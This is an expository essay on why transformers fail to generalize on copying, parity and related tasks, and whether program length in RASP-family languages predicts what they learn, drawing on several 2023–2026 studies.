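In June 2026, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus to copy strings made from two symbols. The strings were between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long, well within what the models can read. All five models became less accurate as the strings got longer, with accuracy often falling well below 50 per cent. Wen and colleagues then fixed the length at 1,000 and built strings by repeating a short block and changing some symbols at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen all did worse when more of the blocks stayed identical, so length was not the only difficulty.

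Not all of these answers were single-pass, because Wen and colleagues set reasoning to low for Gemini. They switched it off for DeepSeek and Qwen, and they name no setting for the other two models.

Their own training runs separate the effect of pretraining from that of the position encoding. They compared rotary encodings with a version called 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a line number and a column number. If the copy starts on a new line, each symbol's source is at a fixed column offset in the line above, however long the string is. They pretrained models with 730 million parameters on either 15 or 100 billion tokens of text, then fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table shows the percentage of strings copied correctly at each length:

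| Encoding | Pretraining tokens | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 15 billion | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary | 100 billion | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 15 billion | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100 billion | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |

More pretraining helped the rotary model at twice the fine-tuning length but not at four times. Changing the positional encoding had a much larger effect. A description language for 2D-RoPE models would need an operation that reads from the same column of the previous line, which C-RASP lacks. With that operation, copying with repeats would have a short program.

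*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) found that leading models copy random strings almost perfectly but often stop early or fail to stop on long runs of one letter. It also proves that some transformers cannot avoid this failure. Attention adds up contributions from all positions, and a computer rounds the total after each addition. After enough identical letters, another one no longer changes the rounded total. The network then gives the same output whether the copy needs one more letter or is finished, so if it writes the last letter correctly, it writes an extra one instead of stopping.

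For a network without position encodings, the totals must stop changing once the run reaches D · 2^p letters, where D is the number of layers and p the number of bits per number. That is 512 letters for two layers at 8 bits, but more than 3 million for 50 layers at 16 bits. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why large models fail on much shorter runs, although the totals may stop changing before that point. The theorem also doesn't cover rotary encodings, but small networks that use them also failed on long runs in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

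The proposed remedy is to rotate the values that attention carries, with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13. A position's remainders when divided by these four numbers identify it uniquely up to 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. Small networks trained this way copied almost perfectly up to about that length, even on strings longer than those in training. Accuracy dropped sharply just past that length on all but the most repetitive strings.

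### Written steps and tools

A model that reasons in writing before it answers runs many passes, as with a scratchpad, so its results are weak evidence about what a single pass can do. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested models separately with and without such reasoning. Without it, Qwen3.5-9B correctly named the nth item from the start of a 20-item list 83.9 per cent of the time, but the nth item from the end only 16.1 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last of four letters wrong in 27 per cent of trials.

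C-RASP doesn't predict this gap, because a program can handle each case separately when lists have at most 20 items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rotary encodings make it hard to subtract one position from another. But much of the gap probably comes from a lack of relevant training. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on questions about positions, its accuracy at indexing Python lists from the end rose from 17 to 71 per cent, with no change to its encoding.

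Allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning raised the average accuracy of the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 63 to 94 per cent, but did not help the two smallest models, which have 2 and 4 billion parameters.

Tools help only if the model doesn't have to copy the data itself. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that models could copy a sequence into a tool call perfectly up to a certain length, beyond which accuracy collapsed and the tool received corrupted data. Passing the tool a reference to the stored input avoids this. Changing how a model produces its output can also help. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced 56 per cent of passages of contract text exactly. The much smaller Qwen3-8B reproduced 16 per cent by itself, but 96 per cent with fine-tuning and a decoding method that constrains it to copy from the source.

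## Is program length what a transformer treats as simple?

Testing Zhou and colleagues' shortest-program principle requires training data that several RASP-L programs fit. The network's answers on new inputs then show which of those programs it resembles.

### Bits that never change in training

Zhou and colleagues ran such a test with the conjunction of 20 bits, which is 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Half of the training examples contained only 1s. The others contained a single 0, always among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were 1 in every example. A network could fit these data by checking all 20 bits or only the first 15. Half of the test examples also contained a 0, but always among the last five bits. A small two-layer transformer got every test example right, so it had learned to check all 20 bits.

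Zhou and colleagues designed the experiment to compare program length with another measure of simplicity, polynomial degree. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, proposed that networks tend to learn the function of lowest degree that fits their training data. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, every function of the bits is a sum of products of bits. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

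½(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − x_1x_2x_3).

Three-bit majority has degree 3 because the longest product in its polynomial contains three bits. Abbe and colleagues compare functions in more detail by adding up the squared coefficients at each degree. Majority has 1/4 at degree 3, nothing at degree 2 and 3/4 at degree 1. The simpler of two functions has the smaller total at the highest degree where their totals differ.

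Suppose the first two voters never both vote −1 in the training data. Then (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) is 0 on every example, and we can add any multiple of it to the function without changing the fit. Adding x_3/2 times this product cancels the degree-3 term and leaves

½(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 − x_1x_3 − x_2x_3).

This function has degree 2 and matches majority on all the training data. But if the first two voters vote −1 and the third votes 1, it gives 1 instead of the majority, −1. Abbe and colleagues proved that some simpler kinds of network converge to the minimum-degree function, and found the same tendency in experiments with transformers.

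On the conjunction data, the minimum-degree function does not depend on the last five bits. We can write any function of the bits as x_20 · P + Q, where P and Q do not involve x_20. Since x_20 is always 1 in training, P + Q fits the data equally well, and every product that contained x_20 becomes one bit shorter. The same step removes the other four bits. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) contains a similar proof. A network that followed the minimum-degree rule would output 1 on every test example and score 50 per cent.

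In RASP-L, by contrast, the shortest program checks everything:

```
output = kqv(seq, 0, 0, ==, default=1)
```

The function `kqv` combines select and aggregate. This call selects the positions that hold a 0 and returns 0 if there are any, or the default, 1, if there are none. Limiting the search to the first 15 positions would add a condition and make the program longer, so program length predicts what the network did.

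A weaker assumption would predict it too. Because a transformer's input keeps tokens and positions apart, a head that learns to attend to 0s in some positions will tend to attend to 0s in others. Nayoung Lee and colleagues found that transformers that had never seen a number beginning with 5 in three-digit sums did surprisingly well on such numbers. Zhou and colleagues interpret this result through program length, but the weaker assumption also explains it. Both explanations fit Zhou and colleagues' report that multilayer perceptrons, which have separate weights for every input bit, do not generalize this way on conjunction.

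In an extended version of their paper, Abbe and colleagues call the conjunction result a boundary case because the function depends on every input bit. They trained transformers on the product of four bits, with one of the four fixed at 1. When the input contained only these four bits, the networks almost recovered the full product. With a few irrelevant bits added, they mostly ignored the fixed bit, as the minimum-degree rule predicts.

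The causal mask also matters. Zhou and colleagues used one, while Abbe and colleagues let every position read every other in their main experiments, so they also tested a causal mask on the product of two bits out of 16, again with one fixed. Without position vectors, the learned function was roughly an even mixture of the true product and the minimum-degree function in two of the eight arrangements. With position vectors, the share of the true product was at most 17 per cent in all eight.

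These results don't count against program length. If a function depends on two bits out of 16, a program has to pick out their positions, and a program that reads one bit is shorter than one that reads two and multiplies them. Both measures therefore predict that the network ignores the fixed bit. They make different predictions for conjunction because it treats all positions alike, but conjunction is only one task.

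### Few rules or few layers?

The strongest evidence against program length as the measure of simplicity comes from ALTA, a language for compiling transition rules into transformer weights. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on up to 40. Both ALTA programs for parity fit such training data. The sequential program has 7 rules and uses about one layer per bit, while the counting program has 31 rules and uses one layer. A network biased toward fewer rules would learn the sequential program.

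To see how each program generalizes once learned, Shaw and colleagues also trained networks on the programs' intermediate steps. This training set only the feed-forward weights, and the compiler supplied the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Strings longer than 20 bits | Strings with more than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|
| On the steps of the sequential program, relative positions | 100 | 100 |
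| On the steps of the counting program | 78 | 50 |
| On answers only, relative positions, 8 layers | 60–65 | 51–52 |
| On answers only, relative positions, 40 layers | 54–55 | 48–51 |
| On answers only, absolute positions | 49–52 | 50–52 |

Every network was perfect at the training lengths. With relative positions, the networks trained only on answers could handle some longer strings, but only those with no more 1s than the training examples. Once the number of 1s rose slightly above 20, each network gave the same answer to every string. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the networks behaved like the 31-rule program, which needs the fewest layers, and that transformers in this setting have no bias toward fewer rules.

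The results are better evidence against the 7-rule sequential program than for the 31-rule counting program, because the networks trained only on answers did clearly worse on long strings than those trained on the counting program's steps. Most of the eight configurations were also poorly suited to the sequential program. Eight layers are too few to run it on 20 bits. If layers don't share weights, each layer needs its own copy of the rules, so 19 layers would need 133 rules, far more than 31. With absolute positions, the untrained vectors for new positions can disrupt either program. Only the 40-layer network with shared weights and relative positions avoided all three problems, and it scored 54 per cent on the longer strings.

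The result was similar on SCAN, the command-translation task. The ALTA program for SCAN generalizes perfectly to the hardest test sets, even after Shaw and colleagues remove every rule that the training examples never use. Because the program can need hundreds of layers, they trained networks with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers. All of them generalized poorly, and adding layers didn't help. Training did not find this program, but the experiment doesn't show what the networks learned instead, or whether that had a shorter description.

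A defender of Zhou and colleagues can reply that transition rules are not lines of RASP-L. The sequential program repeats its rules as often as the input requires, and RASP-L has no such loop, so the shortest-program principle did not predict that the networks would learn it. C-RASP, another language in the RASP family, also describes the failure quite well. A C-RASP program can fit the training data by listing the even counts from 0 to 20, and it then gives the same answer for every higher count, as the networks did.

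This reply works for ordinary transformers, but the 40-layer network with shared weights runs a loop. The sequential program should be short in a language matched to that network, yet training still did not find it. Looped transformers have learned parity when researchers supplied the right number of repetitions for each input, so the loop can be learned with that help.

Shaw and colleagues suggest that the number of layers may be a better predictor of what networks learn than the number of rules. But depth can't be the whole measure either. Counting the 1s takes one layer for both majority and parity, yet transformers generalize to longer inputs only on majority. The difference is in the elementwise step after the count, which is a single threshold for majority and a remainder for parity.

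### What parity costs in different languages

Parity can be one of the simplest tasks or an impossible one, depending on the language:

| Language | Description of parity | Correct at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | 2 states | Yes |
| RASP | 2 lines, 1 layer | Yes |
| RASP-L | No known program | – |
| C-RASP | A list of even counts, which grows with the length | No; no program is |
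| ALTA, one layer | 31 rules for up to 20 ones | No |
| ALTA, repeated layers | 7 rules, about one layer per bit | Yes |

Majority reverses the order, because no finite automaton can decide it, while a C-RASP program needs only two counts and a comparison. An automaton would have to track one symbol's lead over the other, and that lead can grow without limit. The invariance theorem doesn't rule out such reversals between restricted languages.

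Neural networks differ in a similar way. The natural counterpart of a recurrent network is the finite automaton, and Zhou and colleagues note that recurrent networks tend to generalize to longer inputs on parity. Transformers generalize to longer inputs on majority but not on parity. This difference is the best argument for matching the description language to the architecture, since no single ranking of tasks by simplicity would fit both kinds of network.

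If researchers could adjust the language after seeing which tasks transformers learn, they could ensure that those tasks had short programs. Program length therefore explains something only if there are reasons for the language's operations and limits that don't depend on those results.

### Is RASP-L's measure arbitrary?

A language's library functions affect how long its programs look. Zhou and colleagues give one-line programs for conjunction, sorting and copying without repeats. The first two each use one attention operation, but the copying program calls a library function, `induct`, which uses three. One shifts the sequence by a position, another finds the matching symbol, and the last fetches the symbol that followed it. The trained network that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled did the same job with two attention heads in successive layers.

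Zhou and colleagues have independent support for including `induct`, because other researchers had already found induction heads in trained transformers. A fixed library also limits how much anyone can adjust program lengths afterwards. But when programs have between one and ten lines, a single extra function can still change how they rank by length. Comparisons between two formats of the same task are safer. The programs for forward and reversed addition share most of their code, so a new library function would usually shorten both, unless someone wrote it specifically for carries.

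The number of lines is also only a rough guide to the number of layers. In C-RASP, a more precise guide is the program's depth, which is how deeply its counts are nested. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a theorem that C-RASP programs of depth k recognize exactly the languages that fixed-precision transformers with k layers recognize. The bracket program, for example, has depth 2, because it counts violations that themselves depend on counts. The number of definitions affects the network's width. A vector with about two dimensions per definition is enough, and a cleverer encoding might need fewer. A long program whose lines don't depend on one another therefore calls for a wide network but not a deep one.

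RASP is a poor fit for numerical algorithms, and Zhou and colleagues point out that it also limits computation time. Without the minimum and maximum operations, a RASP program can run on a simplified transformer with no softmax, which needs only time proportional to n to compute the next token after n symbols, while ordinary attention can use time proportional to n². RASP may therefore miss algorithms that a real transformer can run. Restricting the claim to symbolic tasks is a fair answer for Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but it leaves out much of what language models do.

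The rules on indices and counts are more suspicious because they exclude exactly the programs for parity and addition that would contradict the known failures. Zhou and colleagues concede that the rules may seem contrived, but they justify restricting counts on the grounds that the standard way to build a counting head needs weights that grow with input length.

Shaw and colleagues offer a more general justification based on minimal programs, in which every part affects some output on the training data. The counting program isn't minimal, and neither is a program that relies on absolute positions, since short training strings never use the vectors for later positions. This criterion therefore explains both of RASP-L's exclusions, and anyone can apply it without knowing how trained networks perform. Shaw and colleagues reduced three parity programs to their minimal versions, which correctly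 predicted how networks trained on the programs' steps would generalize. But minimality isn't sufficient for learning, since the 7-rule program with relative positions is minimal and networks trained on answers alone still didn't learn it.

It is also usually impractical to determine which program is shortest. For a finite training set, a computer could in principle find it by trying programs in order of length, because RASP-L programs always stop. But with 30 choices per line, there are about 6 × 10^14 ten-line programs. In a thesis, Cheng compared program lengths automatically, but only among programs built from a limited set of operations.

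Even with unlimited time, no algorithm can always find the shortest C-RASP program that is equivalent to a given one on inputs of every length. If one could, we could use it to decide whether a program accepts at least one string, by running it on that program and checking whether the result is one of the finitely many shortest programs that reject everything. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

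In practice, then, every stated program length is only an upper bound, as the four-line program for copying with repeats illustrates.

### Short programs and learnable data

Training might not find the shortest program, even if we knew what it was. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* introduces a measure of how hard a task is to learn, called the globality degree. For an input of n tokens, it is the smallest number of tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, provide a non-negligible amount of information about the answer, meaning at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The paper conjectures that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays bounded as n grows.

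The parity of k chosen bits out of n, where k is at most n/2, has globality degree k, because any k − 1 of the chosen bits give no information about the answer. If the network writes out the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two earlier tokens, and the degree falls to 2. For the parity of all n bits, the counts of 0s and 1s determine the answer, so by this measure the task should be easy to learn at the training lengths. This prediction matches Shaw and colleagues' networks, which fit their training data, but not Zhou and colleagues', which didn't. The conjecture concerns what happens as inputs grow, so one failure at a particular size doesn't refute it.

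Globality depends on the data as well as the function. After about 2,000 training steps on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer was more than 80 per cent accurate at deciding whether two vertices were connected. It seems to have used shortcuts, such as how many edges each vertex has. These shortcuts don't help in the cycle task, where the graph is either one cycle of 2n vertices or two cycles of n. The cycle task has a globality degree of at least n, and the paper proves that gradient descent fails on a variant of it. A program that correctly decides whether two vertices are connected has the same length for both datasets, so program length can't explain why the cycle task is so much harder.

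This is a problem for the shortest-program principle, which is a claim about what training finds, but not for the conjecture, which covers only networks that have already fit their training data.

A scratchpad makes the cycle task learnable. The network starts at one of the two vertices and writes down each vertex along the path until it reaches the other or returns to the start. Each step is a simple lookup, so the next-token program should be short. But when every training path had 6 steps, the network failed on 12-step paths, even though the graphs had the same number of vertices. This failure is consistent with program length as the measure of simplicity because, as with counts of a single length, a program that stops after a fixed number of steps also fits the training data. When the researchers hid all but the latest state, so that the network could no longer rely on how many steps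 it had taken, it generalized to the longer paths.

### Other ways to measure simplicity

Zhou and colleagues suggest two refinements. The first is parallel depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that each depend on the previous one. It removes the problem of lines that share a layer, and it fits Shaw and colleagues' finding that networks tend toward shallow solutions. But it still needs limits on the elementwise operations, or parity would count as no harder than majority.

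Their other suggestion is to measure a function's complexity without a programming language, as the smallest total size of weights among transformers that still compute the function when small random errors disturb their weights. The robustness requirement prevents a network from storing a large table in the far decimal places of a few weights. This measure would cover numerical algorithms and would not depend on a library. But it is probably as hard to calculate as program length, and it gives researchers no readable program to check in advance. The most similar formal measure is the complexity penalty of Huang and colleagues' idealized learner.

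A further option is to build simplicity into training. In their 2025 work, Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to minimize

−log_2 α(h) − log_2 p(Y | X, h),

where h stands for the network's weights, X for the inputs and Y for the correct answers. This is the two-part total of the minimum description length principle, with the weights as the hypothesis. Their cost in bits depends on α, which gives each setting of the weights a probability in advance. The choice of α plays the same role as the choice of a description language.

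They prove that some choices make the minimum total approach the best that any such code can achieve, up to a constant, as the network grows. In the proof, ALTA compiles an interpreter for a Turing machine into a transformer, and extra input tokens hold the program, so the description length of the weights is essentially the program's length. The layers share their weights, so a loop can repeat without adding much to that length. This is close to the opposite of RASP-L, because the language is general-purpose and not specific to what is easy for a transformer. The constant may also be much larger than the differences between simple tasks, which is the usual problem with measuring simplicity by program length.

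For training, Shaw and colleagues used a practical version of α that gives weights a shorter description when they cluster tightly around a few shared values. In their parity experiment, training on this objective from random weights ended with a description more than 3,000 times as long as the hand-built solution's. Accuracy on longer strings was only four percentage points above the 56.4 per cent that ordinary training reached.

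They looked for the cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. In that network, the separate clusters in α merged into a single peak, so precise weights took many bits to encode. Ordinary training has no explicit penalty for long descriptions, so there is even less reason to assume that it always finds the shortest program.

Abbe and colleagues had more success penalizing one particular kind of complexity. Their target function was a sum of 15 products, each of three neighbouring bits on a circle. The training data never contained the pattern in which the first three bits were all −1, and an ordinary transformer failed to learn the product of those three bits. When the researchers penalized the network for changing its output when the input bits were shuffled, it recovered most of the missing product, and its average error on the unseen inputs fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The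 penalty worked even though the true function stays the same only when the bits rotate around the circle, not under every shuffle, but the researchers still had to know roughly which symmetry to encourage.
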